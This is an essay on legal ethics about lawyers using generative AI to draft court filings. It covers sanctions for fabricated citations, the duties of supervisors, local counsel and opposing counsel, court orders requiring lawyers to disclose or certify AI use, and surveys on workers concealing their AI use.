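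In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal expenses in the Delaware Court of Chancery, the plaintiffs filed a brief containing invented quotations and legal propositions. The responsible lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Opponents pointed out the errors five days after the filing, and later objected that the corrected version still mischaracterized the cases. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the cases were real, and the correction had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of them.

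Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026) covers an earlier ruling in the same case, in which the court demanded to know how the lawyers had used AI and what policies the firm had. The firm had a policy and had trained more than 200 employees. By Brinsa's account, the court spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500. To catch these errors, a signer would have had to read each case against the sentence citing it, which can take hours for a long brief.

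In *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, a Delaware patent case that Judge Jennifer Choe-Groves decided in August 2026, the parties disagreed about what certain terms in the patent meant. The patent owner's lawyer had an AI program called Strongsuit outline his reply brief, then used further prompts to complete a first draft. One page of the draft argued for a different meaning from the one his client had been advancing. He edited the draft by jumping from section to section, and missed that page. He said the legal authorities were authentic. He found the mistake himself and told the other side, and Choe-Groves decided not to sanction him, partly because he disclosed it so quickly.

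He already knew that AI had written the page, so he would have learned nothing from an origin label. But a second reader who was told that the reply was an AI draft, edited in pieces and never read through, would have had good reason to read it from start to finish and compare it with the client's earlier position.

A defender of the argument could answer that the signer's duty covers the whole brief, not just its citations, and that anyone who knew the case and read this brief carefully would have caught the mistake. That seems right for *Disruptive Resources*. It is less convincing when the draft leaves out an argument, since no sentence in the brief would prompt a reader to check for it. The reader has to know the earlier filings or think of the argument independently. A needless concession can also look like a sensible choice by a colleague who knows the client better. A reader who learns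 that no such colleague made the choice has reason to reconsider it.

Factual claims raise the same problem. Suppose co-counsel's section on damages in the invented packaging brief gives a price from a supply contract. Local counsel has no time to open every contract, and Rule 11 requires a reasonable inquiry, which may include some reliance on a colleague. If a lawyer at the second firm copied the price from the signed contract, it may be reasonable to rely on that lawyer. If the price came from a chatbot's summary of several hundred pages and nobody opened the contract, that reliance is probably unreasonable. In this example, the origin of the text helps determine how much the signer must check.

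### Supervisors and what they know

Many supervisors do not sign the document. Their duty is to make reasonable efforts, and what is reasonable depends partly on what they know. California's Rule 5.1, which Kang applied in *Hill*, is like the ABA's model rule in making supervisors responsible for a violation that they learn of in time and ignore. With that provision alone, supervisors would have an incentive not to ask. Under an official comment to the rule, however, a supervisor who fails to make reasonable efforts breaks the rule even without knowing about the specific conduct, which removes much of that incentive.

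The ABA applied its model rules to AI in Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which Browning and Brescia reprint in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*. Managers must set clear policies on which uses of generative AI the firm permits. Supervisors must make reasonable efforts to see that lawyers and other staff are trained in the tools and their risks, and that they comply with their professional duties when using them.

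Under the same opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to reread the full set. A supervisor can't apply that advice without knowing which tool the drafter used and what for. The opinion makes no such allowance for citations in a court filing, all of which a lawyer must still check.

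California's proposed amendments on AI policies and staff instructions mainly address what happens before anyone writes a draft. A supervisor could do a lot to meet these standards by learning how the office generally uses AI, without receiving a notice with each document. That general knowledge is less useful when the text comes from outside the office, as it did in *Mattox* and *Lacey*.

The main weakness of the argument that origin is irrelevant is its assumption that, because signers must check a document regardless, nobody needs to tell them where it came from. Towns put up signs near schools even though drivers must always watch for children. In the sanctions cases, signers who had a clear duty to check every citation checked few or none. Telling such signers that AI was used might prompt a check that the duty alone did not, which would make disclosure worthwhile even if no court excused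 a signer who wasn't told.

### Whether disclosure could become an excuse for not reading

Opponents of a disclosure duty reply that it might make people read less carefully. A drafter who writes "prepared with AI" at the top of a memo may feel that checking it is now the supervisor's job. A supervisor who usually sees such notices may relax when one is missing, even though the drafter could have forgotten to add it or hidden the AI use.

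There is some evidence that knowing a text's source can reassure readers. In *Johnson*, the lawyer who filed the motions did not check the new citations because he knew that a partner had added them. In *Hill*, the firm's owner had read CoCounsel's disclaimer about accuracy, but he told Kang that a sales representative had said there was "no way" it could invent a case. A note that the associate had used CoCounsel might well have reassured him. The effect of a disclosure probably depends on what the reader already believes about the source, and two cases are too few to show which effect is more common.

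A signer should not be legally excused because nobody mentioned AI, since Kang and Robertson based responsibility on the lawyers' failure to check and supervise. A drafter who did mention it would still be responsible for any false citations. A disclosure rule could state this expressly. Such a rule would not stop a tired partner from reading less carefully, but the same partner may already be relying on an associate's good reputation.

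### Whether ignorance reduces the penalty

In November 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had breached professional conduct rules over a brief containing authorities that AI had invented. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them but spared local counsel, though he was also in breach, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. He said he had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Both facts could plausibly explain the leniency, but neither means that he did not know AI had been used.

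Courts have treated other local counsel differently. Local counsel in *Mattox* had joined the case "as a favor" and never met the client or reviewed a filing. Robertson publicly reprimanded him and barred him from sponsoring out-of-state lawyers for twelve months, but did not fine him. Local counsel in *Lexos* had to pay $1,000 despite having read both briefs.

Not knowing that AI was used does not seem to be a strong mitigating factor in itself. Supervisors who did not know are often punished less than the person who used it, but they usually also did less work on the filing. In *Lexos*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) expressly set the penalties in proportion to each lawyer's role. *Johnson* better separates the effect of ignorance from that of role. The practice group leader did not know about ChatGPT and barely looked at the motions, yet he received the same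 sanctions as the partner who had used it. In *Hill*, the associate who used CoCounsel paid no fine, while her boss paid $1,001.

Seniority and candor seem to explain these results better than ignorance does. Kang gave the associate credit for being junior and for responding the same day. In *Mattox*, Robertson first considered fining the drafter $10,000 to $15,000, but reduced the amount because he believed the lawyers were contrite.

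If local counsel reliably gets a lighter penalty when a brief arrives at noon for filing at five, local counsel has less reason to insist on getting it two days earlier. The 48-hour arrangement in *Lifetime Well* gives the lawyers a better incentive.

### What opposing counsel must check

Some courts now expect lawyers to catch the other side's fabricated citations too. These lawyers are outside the delegation chain and can't count on being told how the other side made its draft, so their duty can't depend on knowing the draft's origin. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* traces the trend to *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal decided in September 2025. The court fined the lawyer who filed the fabricated material $10,000. It refused to award attorney fees to the other side, whose lawyers had not alerted the court and seemed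 to have learned of the problem from the court's order.

In *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), a Minnesota trial judge found several nonexistent cases cited in a motion to send a dispute to arbitration. The judge denied the motion and asked the opposing lawyer why he had not noticed the fake cases. The judge wrote that lawyers must do a "basic cite-check" of each other's cases, but did not sanction the opposing lawyer because he had cited no fake cases himself, ABA Journal reports.

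The harshest result came in a dispute over custody of a dog. One former partner's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other partner's lawyer replied without noticing, then put the same cases into a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. The first lawyer's client appealed because the order relied on fake law. In March 2026, a California appeals court agreed that this was an error, but held that he had forfeited the point because his own lawyer had failed to verify the citations.

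Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, told ABA Journal that sanctioning lawyers whose own submissions are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope". His objection is strong in a case like *Nuvola*, where the lawyer only failed to notice someone else's mistake. It does not apply to the dog case, because that lawyer put the fake cases into her own document. In *Noland*, the lawyers lost a possible award but paid no penalty.

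Opponents also have a financial reason to look for errors. In October 2026 a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his AI-generated citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Lawyers who join in after the court or someone else has noted the errors may earn nothing, as Barago (2026) explains in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*. Some judges also wait to see whether opponents will notice false citations before raising them, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania did in *Lifetime Well* (2026).

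Opposing lawyers are good at spotting citations to nonexistent cases because they gain by exposing them. They have no such reason to point out a concession that helps their own client, or a strong argument the other side forgot to make. In *Disruptive Resources*, the defendants responded to the mistaken AI-drafted argument, and the patent owner's own lawyer reported the mistake.

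## Disclosing and certifying AI use to courts

Opponents and judges usually find a false citation only after a lawyer has filed it. Since 2023 some courts have tried to act sooner by requiring lawyers to state whether AI helped write a filing or whether anyone checked the result. A single judge can impose this requirement through a standing order, which applies to all cases before that judge, or a whole court can adopt a rule.

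Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas issued the first such order on 30 May 2023, three days after *The New York Times* reported on *Mata*. Grossman, Grimm and Brown (2023) quote it in their critique, *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* Everyone appearing in a case had to certify either that generative AI would draft no part of any filing or that a human would check what it drafted, "using print reporters or traditional legal databases". The certificate was due at the lawyer's first appearance, before most of the briefs existed, so the lawyer was in effect promising how colleagues would work in the months ahead.

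Nine days later Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade required lawyers to file a notice with any text they had drafted by prompting a generative AI program. The notice had to identify the program and "the specific portions" it had helped to draft. Vaden's stated worry was that confidential business information would be exposed, so lawyers also had to certify that their use of the program had not exposed any. A finished brief doesn't show what a colleague typed into a chatbot, so the lawyer signing it would have to ask colleagues before honestly certifying this.

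Some later orders only remind lawyers of their existing duties. Others require lawyers to disclose that they used AI, identify the tool and the passages, certify that a person checked the result, or do some combination of these.

### What a signer must find out to comply

Suppose the Kansas judge in the packaging company's case had such an order, and local counsel received the brief at noon and had to comply by five.

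If the order only repeated existing duties, local counsel would have nothing extra to find out, because they could check the cases without knowing that the student had used a chatbot. Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes of Chicago required disclosure in his June 2023 order, but he also wrote that he would keep presuming that filers, as "living, breathing, thinking human beings", had read every case they cited. New York's state courts now have a similar rule, Part 161. According to Black (2026), in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, lawyers and parties who plan to use AI must understand its limits and make sure that their submissions are accurate and cite no fictitious authority.

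A rule requiring disclosure of AI use depends on a fact that local counsel does not have. The Northern District of Texas adopted such a rule for the whole district in September 2024. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an English consultation paper that surveys foreign rules, quotes its requirement that a brief prepared using generative AI "must disclose this fact on the first page". In the packaging case, only the student knows that AI was used, and that information would have to pass to the associate, then co-counsel, the partner and finally local counsel in Kansas. If each person passed it on nine times out of ten, it would reach local counsel about two times in three.

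The Texas rule applies to the brief, whoever used the AI. Florida's Eleventh Judicial Circuit, the trial courts of Miami-Dade County, instead applied its January 2026 order to "any attorney or self-represented litigant who uses" a generative AI tool in preparing a filing, as quoted in Esquire Solutions' *Florida Trial Courts Demand Disclosure of AI Use in Pleadings*. The student is neither, and local counsel used no AI. A judge would probably not accept that excuse from the firm, which answers for its staff, but the wording suits a lawyer working alone much better than a chain of delegation.

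In May 2025 Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania required filers to "identify precisely what portion or portions of the document contain the generated content", along with the tool and how they used it. To identify those portions, local counsel would need the student's chat and the associate's successive drafts, not just a message. The list could be useful. In *Lexos*, it would have led a reader to the passages with most of the citations.

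The wording of a certification matters because it determines who has to do the checking. The January form in Miami-Dade stated that authorities and facts "have been independently reviewed and verified for accuracy", so local counsel could apparently rely on the associate's check. Eleven days later, the Seventeenth Judicial Circuit, which covers neighboring Broward County, adopted a form stating that the signer "has independently verified the accuracy of every citation". To sign that form, local counsel would have to open the cases personally. Judge Cronan of the Southern District of New York goes further and requires filers to describe "in detail the steps taken to verify" AI-generated authorities and facts, according to a 2026 survey by Yeary for the Drug and Device Law blog. A signer who relied on someone else's check would need a record of that check to write the description.

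A signer who has personally checked everything can truthfully certify that the citations are accurate without knowing who or what drafted them. But both Florida forms also included a statement that AI was used, which the signer cannot confirm by checking the filing. Esquire Solutions reports that many firms now put an AI certification in every relevant filing. This protects signers who don't know whether AI was used, but the judge can't tell from a routine certification whether AI was used in a particular brief.

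Lawyers need to know the most about how a filing was prepared when a court bans AI. Yeary describes an order in the Western District of North Carolina under which every filing must come with a certificate that nobody used AI in the research, except AI built into traditional legal research tools. To sign it honestly, local counsel would need a truthful "no" from everyone who researched the brief. Judge Newman of the Southern District of Ohio bans AI in preparing filings but exempts legal and internet search engines and Microsoft's office products. Those search engines and office products now include generative AI, so the exemption, read literally, could cover a good deal of it.

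The law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a searchable tracker of American courts, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*. In mid-2026 it labeled 145 entries as requiring disclosure, verification or both, 5 as prohibiting AI and 357 as suggesting caution. The entries include court decisions as well as orders and rules, and one entry can apparently have several labels. Because the 145 also combine disclosure with verification, the tracker does not show how many judges require lawyers to disclose AI use. Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders* gives an earlier count of only federal judges' standing orders. There were 23 as of February 2024, issued by about 2% of more than 1,600 district and magistrate judges.

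### What counts as using AI

Many court orders conflate generative AI with AI in general, as the UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out. In June 2023, Judge Michael Baylson of Philadelphia required disclosure if a lawyer had used AI "in any way". Read literally, this covered an ordinary case search, because Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to rank search results for decades.

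The Federal Court of Canada has required declarations about AI since December 2023. *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar's & litigants' non-disclosure* (Schmitz, 2024) describes a video in which Justice Alan Diner, who chairs the court's technology committee, explains when lawyers must declare AI use. He says they should ask whether AI is doing something they would once have done themselves or given to an associate or student. If it is, AI is a "co-author" and they must declare it. They do not need to declare a grammar check, but they must declare asking generative AI for the leading cases, even if a person then confirms that all of them exist.

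The Florida circuits also tried to draw a clearer line. They issued matching orders in May 2026, according to WLRN's *Broward, Miami Dade courts issue order transparency on AI usage* (2026). The Miami-Dade order, the Eleventh Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Filings by Attorneys and Self-Represented Litigants* (2026), exempts routine research on AI legal research platforms and edits for grammar, spelling or clarity. The table applies five of these rules, read literally, to three common uses of AI.

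| Rule | Grammar checker | Legal database with built-in AI | AI outline that a person rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge Baylson, 2023 | Disclose if it uses AI | Disclose | Disclose |
| Judge Vaden, 2023 | Probably exempt | Disclose only if it helps draft text | Unclear |
| Miami-Dade, January 2026 | Disclose if the AI is generative | Disclose if the AI is generative | Disclose |
| Miami-Dade, May 2026 | Exempt | Exempt for routine research | Probably disclose |
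| Federal Court of Canada | Exempt | Exempt, unless generative AI supplies content or picks the cases | Disclose |

In 2023, Grossman and colleagues used grammar checkers and legal databases as examples to show how vague the early court orders on AI were. They noted that Grammarly already described itself as a generative AI writing assistant, and they saw no risk of fake citations in searching a legal database in plain English. That is true of searches that return real cases, but database companies now also sell tools that write answers, such as Lexis+ AI, which the clerk in *Lifetime Well* used. In *Hussein v Canada* (2025), a lawyer used Visto.ai, a research tool for immigration practitioners, which invented two cases and miscited a third, according to Bennett Jones' *Update Requirements and Guidelines From Canadian Regulators*.

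The May order in Miami-Dade names Lexis+ AI as an example of generative AI but exempts "routine research" on such platforms. A clerk who used it the way the clerk in *Lifetime Well* did might therefore have nothing to disclose.

Exempting AI edits for clarity from disclosure is risky too. The drafter in *Mattox* asked ChatGPT to improve his writing, and by his account it changed his citations. The Miami-Dade exemption applies only if the filer drafted and verified the substance, but a lawyer who believes the program changed nothing important won't think to disclose using it.

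In the case of the rewritten outline, the brief may contain none of the chatbot's sentences, so a lawyer might have had no AI-drafted passages to list for Judge Vaden. Yet the outline may have determined which arguments the brief makes and which it omits. Diner's test covers this use because it depends on the work AI did rather than on whether its words remain. The test is harder to apply when a lawyer reads a chatbot's summary and then writes the whole brief alone, because the lawyer may not know whether the summary contributed to it.

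### The Fifth Circuit and Florida

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed making every filer certify either that no generative AI had helped prepare the document or that a human had checked the AI-generated text. Thirteen judges, professors and practitioners commented, and many argued that existing rules already required accuracy, as the court's chief judge recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026). The court dropped the proposal for that reason in June 2024 and posted a reminder on its website instead.

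In *Fletcher*, decided in February 2026, a lawyer was appealing penalties that a trial judge had imposed on a colleague and their firm for suing without enough investigation. Her reply brief contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements of law or fact. When the appeals judges asked her to explain, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When they asked about AI directly, she admitted using it, but only to organize her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The judges found none of the quotations in the free case databases she named and concluded that AI had written much or all of the brief. They fined her $2,500 under a rule on conduct unbecoming a lawyer and their inherent power to punish abuse, and said she would probably have paid less if she had been more forthright.

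The existing rules gave the judges enough power to punish her. But the reminder had not stopped her, and Elrod wrote that the wider problem was "getting worse—not better". Under the rejected certificate rule, she would have faced the question of AI before she filed, rather than three months afterward. It is hard to know whether that would have helped, since a lawyer who misled judges under direct questioning might well have signed a false certificate. She was also the only signer, so little can be learned from the case about how such a certificate would work when several firms contribute to a brief.

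In Florida, January orders in Miami-Dade and Broward required disclosure of any use of generative AI in preparing a filing, and May orders added exemptions. Nine days after Miami-Dade's May order, the Supreme Court of Florida amended the statewide rule on signatures in *In re: Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*. From 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a filing represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A companion order, *In re: Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), bars other Florida courts from imposing their own disclosure or certification requirements about AI, so the May orders lasted less than four weeks. The court called the local orders "reasonable and motivated by valid concerns" but objected to the patchwork they had created.

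The Florida rule would not require local counsel to ask anyone about AI. Signers vouch for "good grounds" only to the best of their knowledge, information and belief, but the new clause on authorities is stricter because it has no such qualification. If a signer reasonably trusted a colleague's check and the colleague was wrong, the signer would still have made an untrue statement, although the court would not have to impose a penalty. The clause would not help reveal a needless concession or a missing argument.

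Black thinks that putting the duty in a rule at all "borders on absurd", because lawyers should have been checking their authorities all along. Black seems right about lawyers' duties, but the Florida justices mainly wanted to replace the local orders with something uniform, and they could hardly have done that without amending the rule.

### Canada, New South Wales and England

Canada has the best figures on compliance. The Federal Court's notice requires any document with AI-generated content to disclose the use of AI in its first paragraph, according to Pharma in Brief's *Federal Court notice on use of artificial intelligence in court proceedings* (2024). In May 2024 the court added an assurance that judges would not think worse of a filing because of the declaration. Schmitz reports that the court had received two declarations by November.

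The final count for 2024 was "only three or four" declarations among almost 28,000 filings, Chief Justice Paul Crampton said in an interview reported in CBA National's *'If you're going to be using AI, we want to know'*. If only 1% of those filings had AI-generated content, fewer than 1.5% of the documents that needed a declaration had one. Crampton said people might not be using AI, might not know about the notice, or might be deliberately ignoring it. Diner was certain that more than two of the year's cases had involved AI. In June 2025 the court warned that ignoring the notice could lead to a costs award or contempt proceedings, Bennett Jones reports.

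Diner also addressed lawyers who do not know how a document was produced. A lawyer who takes over a file should ask the previous lawyer, or a client who used to be self-represented, about AI use. If that fails and the lawyer still suspects AI, Diner would like the declaration to state the suspicion. Local counsel could then truthfully write "I suspect that AI was used", which a form requiring a flat statement would not allow. Most lawyers would presumably call their colleagues in Chicago before writing this about them.

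The Supreme Court of New South Wales has different rules on AI use for evidence and for written submissions. According to the Civil Justice Council's summary of the court's practice note, affidavits and witness statements must state that AI did not generate their content. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions, but the author must then verify in the text that the authorities exist, are accurate and are relevant to the proceedings, and someone has to read them to confirm relevance.

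England and Wales may soon take a similar approach. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, published its final report in October 2026 with 15 recommendations. It decided against a general duty for lawyers to declare AI use in statements of case or written arguments, or to name the tools, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. Lawyers would remain responsible under their existing professional duties. In its February consultation paper, the Council worried that AI was becoming so built into legal software that lawyers would struggle to say when they had used it. Its working group was split over whether AI legal research software should count.

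Witnesses would face stricter rules. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) reports that a witness of fact would have to declare that AI had not "generated or influenced" the substance of the statement, because the evidence should be in the witness's own words. Expert witnesses would have to explain AI's part in their reports in enough detail for opponents to test the evidence. The committee that writes the civil procedure rules would still have to turn these recommendations into a practice direction.

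The distinction is sensible because a judge can look up a case but not a witness's memory, so how the memory reached the page matters more. But solicitors usually prepare witness statements, and a trainee may have asked AI to summarize the interview. The trainee would need to tell the solicitor, and the solicitor would need to tell the witness, before anyone could make the declaration honestly.

### The objections of Grossman, Grimm and Brown

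Maura Grossman and Daniel Brown are professors of computer science at the University of Waterloo, and Paul Grimm is a retired federal judge. They object to standing orders on AI partly because they think the orders are redundant. Rule 11 already covers briefs, a parallel rule covers the papers that parties exchange when gathering evidence, and lawyers have professional duties of competence, candor and confidentiality. If the penalties for violating these rules and duties do not deter a careless lawyer, the three doubt that one judge's order will.

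Judge Kang told Law360 in early 2024 that lawyers kept claiming not to know that AI makes things up, so he saw his order as a way to educate them. In *AI Disclosures in Court Filings*, Christopher Benjamin, a county judge in Miami-Dade, likewise defended the January order there as reinforcing longstanding duties. Kang had a fair point at the time, but a plain warning would educate lawyers just as well as a disclosure form, and Grossman and colleagues don't object to warnings. Claims of ignorance are also much less believable now. Elrod wrote in *Fletcher* that ignorance was no longer an excuse, if it ever had been.

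Judge Gene Pratter of Pennsylvania gave Law360 a better argument for disclosure. She compared her AI order to another of her orders, which required self-represented people to say whether a lawyer had helped them. Grossman and colleagues themselves accept that courts may require self-represented people to disclose help with drafting. They could reply that self-represented people have no license to lose, while a lawyer who signs a filing is already accountable for it. But a judge who cares about undisclosed help from a lawyer could also care about undisclosed help from AI.

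Their complaint about vague definitions seems to have had some effect on what later judges wrote. The May orders in Florida addressed both grammar checkers and databases, but the exemptions could let through the kinds of errors that worried the judges.

They also objected that the orders differed from judge to judge. Some federal districts had two or three versions by early 2024, and Grimm told Law360 that lawyers who practice in several courts were bound to make mistakes. Neither Kang nor Pratter responded to this objection in the article. Grossman and colleagues would prefer a single rule for each court, adopted after public comment, if a court needs one at all. Northern Texas has since adopted a district-wide rule, and the Florida justices gave uniformity as their main reason for acting.

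Another worry is that the orders will discourage useful work with AI, especially by people who cannot afford a lawyer. Grossman pointed to the burden of saving every prompt, and to an order by Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of California that requires lead trial counsel to personally verify AI-generated content. In large cases, she said, lead counsel does not usually check the citations in every motion. That is true, but the lead lawyer in *Lexos* read neither brief, and a rule requiring him to read them would have helped somewhat. However, his duty to check would have depended on someone telling him that ChatGPT had been used.

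Grossman and colleagues asked when a disclosure starts to reveal a lawyer's strategy or work product, the preparatory material that opponents are not normally entitled to see. A list of tools, prompts and passages could reveal much more than a one-line certificate. Yeary advises lawyers to read opponents' certifications closely because they offer "a roadmap" for challenging the opponents' filings. A lawyer who expects this scrutiny has a reason to interpret AI "use" as narrowly as possible.

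### Whether the rules change behavior

No study seems to have compared filings under such orders with filings elsewhere. Grossman and colleagues predicted that the orders would discourage AI use, and Kang hoped that they would educate lawyers, but neither cited data on the orders' effects. The Canadian figures show that lawyers and litigants can almost entirely ignore a disclosure rule in its first year, but not whether lawyers who make the declaration check more carefully.

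Any benefit of disclosure might come before the brief reaches the court. Esquire Solutions argues that mandatory disclosure will start conversations about AI inside law firms and help managers meet their duty to supervise. This is plausible because a partner who must sign a statement about AI has a reason to ask the associate about it, though a blanket certification on every filing would remove that reason.

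Many federal courts assign cases to judges at random, so a researcher could sample briefs filed with judges who have standing orders on AI and with judges in the same district who don't, then check every citation. Counting sanctions would be easier but misleading, because a judge who cares enough about AI to write a standing order probably also looks harder for fake cases.

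## Telling supervisors, co-counsel and clients about AI use

A partner who must sign a court-required statement about AI use has to rely on what the people who wrote the brief are willing to disclose. The drafter could have a duty to mention AI use when handing over the work, whether or not anyone asks, or the person receiving the work could have a duty to ask. The ABA's model rules don't spell out either duty, though the "reasonable efforts" they require of supervisors might well include asking.

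### The case for each duty

The drafter knows the most about how the work was produced and can easily pass that on, as the student in the packaging case could have done in one sentence. A duty to disclose AI use also works between firms, where co-counsel may have no authority to question each other. The special master in *Lacey* took this view when he blamed the partner who had sent out the AI-assisted outline without saying where it came from.

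However, drafters can disclose AI use only if they recognize it. In *Mezu v. Mezu*, a 2025 Maryland appeal, a law clerk who was not a lawyer used ChatGPT and several legal research sites without understanding that this was AI use. The case appears in a chart of sanctions attached to *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), a New York decision.

If only some drafters follow a duty to disclose AI use, a supervisor can't infer much from the absence of a disclosure. Suppose nine in ten outlines involve AI and half of the students who used it say so. Then 82% of the outlines without a disclosure will still involve AI.

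A duty to ask about AI use puts the burden of raising it on the person with more power and less to lose. If the partner routinely asks everyone, a student who says that a chatbot wrote the outline is less likely to feel that this is a confession. The partner can also ask a more useful question than whether AI was involved, such as which of the eight cases the student has read.

Asking whether AI was used works badly when the text comes from someone more senior. In *Johnson*, a partner added the ChatGPT citations to a junior colleague's motion, and few junior lawyers would question a partner about research methods. Requiring the partner to disclose the AI use would have been more realistic. Asking also depends on an honest and well-informed answer, which the supervisors in *Lifetime Well* and at Pinsent Masons did not get.

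### What asking could have achieved in Cassata

In *Cassata*, the owners of a Long Island house that collapsed during building work sued their architect and asked the court to strike the architect's 36 defenses. An associate at the architect's law firm, who had joined the bar about a year earlier, wrote the opposing papers. The papers cited two nonexistent cases, quoted words that no court had written and used two real cases for points those cases didn't support. The owners' lawyers found that she had copied much of the text from another lawyer's brief in an unrelated case, where the judge had already complained about nonexistent authorities.

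The decision doesn't record that anyone asked the associate about AI before the filing. Her supervisor said that, at his level of review, he had seen no hint of copying or AI. When the owners objected, he and another senior colleague revised her letter to the court, which contained an apology for "citation inaccuracies" but no explanation of where the text had come from. At the hearing in December 2025, she denied using AI for her research and said that she had found the brief on Westlaw and pasted it in without checking it.

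Justice Linda Kevins was not convinced and thought it more likely that the associate had relied on AI, partly because the argument fitted the case so poorly. The supervisor thought that the firm had acquired the AI version of Westlaw a couple of months earlier, but he didn't use it and did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". *Beyond the Mirage* (2026), a New York State Bar Association article, takes the decision to mean that the associate was apparently untruthful. The evidence for this seems thin, because a brief copied from another case would also fit badly, and the invented quotation turned up only in her papers and in the brief she had copied.

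Asking her before the filing whether she had used AI might not have helped her supervisor. If she was telling the judge the truth, she would have said no, and the false citations would still have gone to the court. If she was lying to the judge, she might well have lied to her supervisor too. He would also have had trouble following up, because he wasn't sure which tools the firm had. Asking her to show him the cases would have exposed the problem either way, since two of them didn't exist.

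Kevins held that a lawyer who did not know how to use the firm's AI research tool could not properly supervise an associate's use of it. She found that the supervisor and the firm had breached New York's version of Rule 5.1. She fined the supervisor and the associate $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 toward the owners' legal fees. The AI rules in the firm's handbook did not cover copying a brief that someone else had written with AI. The supervisor conceded that this might be a gap in the policy.

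### How often people hide AI use

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed workers for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. The survey covered more than 32,000 workers in 47 countries, and 58% of them intentionally used AI at work, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. HCAMag's *Workers admit to hiding use of AI in their work* reports that 57% had not been open about their AI use or had avoided revealing it. In Australia the figure was 51%. That category includes both someone who once did not mention AI in an email and someone who hides it every day.

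A newer survey of 1,006 US knowledge workers, run by the software company Atlassian in April and May 2026, had very different results. It found that 94% used AI at work and that nearly 80% were open about it with their managers and peers. Habits may have changed in the year or so between the surveys, and American office workers may differ from workers elsewhere. The questions also differ. A student could truthfully tell Atlassian that the partner knows about the chatbot, and still send the partner an outline without mentioning that the chatbot wrote it. Neither survey measures how often drafters disclose AI use in a particular document.

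Freelancers have more reason than many people to keep quiet about using AI. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelancers and their clients, points out that they depend on public reviews and platform scores for their next job. Law firms sometimes buy drafts from freelancers too. In *Dehghani v. Castro*, a 2025 New Mexico case in Kevins's chart, a lawyer paid a company called LAWCLERK to have a brief drafted, and the brief cited nonexistent cases. The court fined the lawyer who signed it $1,500 and ordered him to report the drafter to the disciplinary authorities.

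*The Fabricated Front* (2026), an analysis of 1,250 interviews with professionals that the AI company Anthropic collected, offers a less obvious reason why workers may not disclose AI use. Colleagues treat careful wording as a sign of attention and distinctive phrasing as a sign of personality. A worker who admits that AI wrote a memo loses the credit that its wording would have earned.

### What disclosure costs the drafter

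The NYSBA article says there is no shame in using generative AI and that it is unclear why lawyers so often deny it. Fear of sanctions probably explains much of the denial once a judge is asking. Experiments on ordinary workplaces suggest that people also have reason not to disclose their AI use much earlier.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, reported 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. The tasks ranged from analytics to art. More than 5,000 people took part, and disclosure consistently lowered trust, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Trust fell by 18% in one setting and 20% in another. Disclosure lowered trust whether it was voluntary or mandatory, and even when the person had used AI only for proofreading.

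In a follow-up study, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann looked for the reasons by analyzing written interviews and then running an experiment with invented scenarios. Participants who learned that a person had used AI thought the person was working in a less typical way, was less committed to the job and was less authentic. These judgments accounted for the loss of trust, and a supplementary experiment replicated the pattern. If AI use lowers trust because it seems atypical, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, though doubts about commitment and authenticity might persist.

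Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, studied judgments of competence and motivation in four preregistered experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected colleagues to think less of them for using AI, and they were right. In an earlier version of the work, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier and less competent than those who got other help or none. In a hiring task with real incentives, people who did not use AI hired AI users less often. eWeek's *AI Adoption Barrier That Managers Might Overlook, Says Duke Researchers* reports that the penalty was smaller when AI suited the task.

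Participants in other experiments had money at stake. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI recommendations when an evaluator could see how many they had accepted, and their performance fell. Evaluators penalized workers slightly more for accepting three extra AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. Workers judged this way would do better to work unaided and make an occasional mistake than to be seen accepting good advice.

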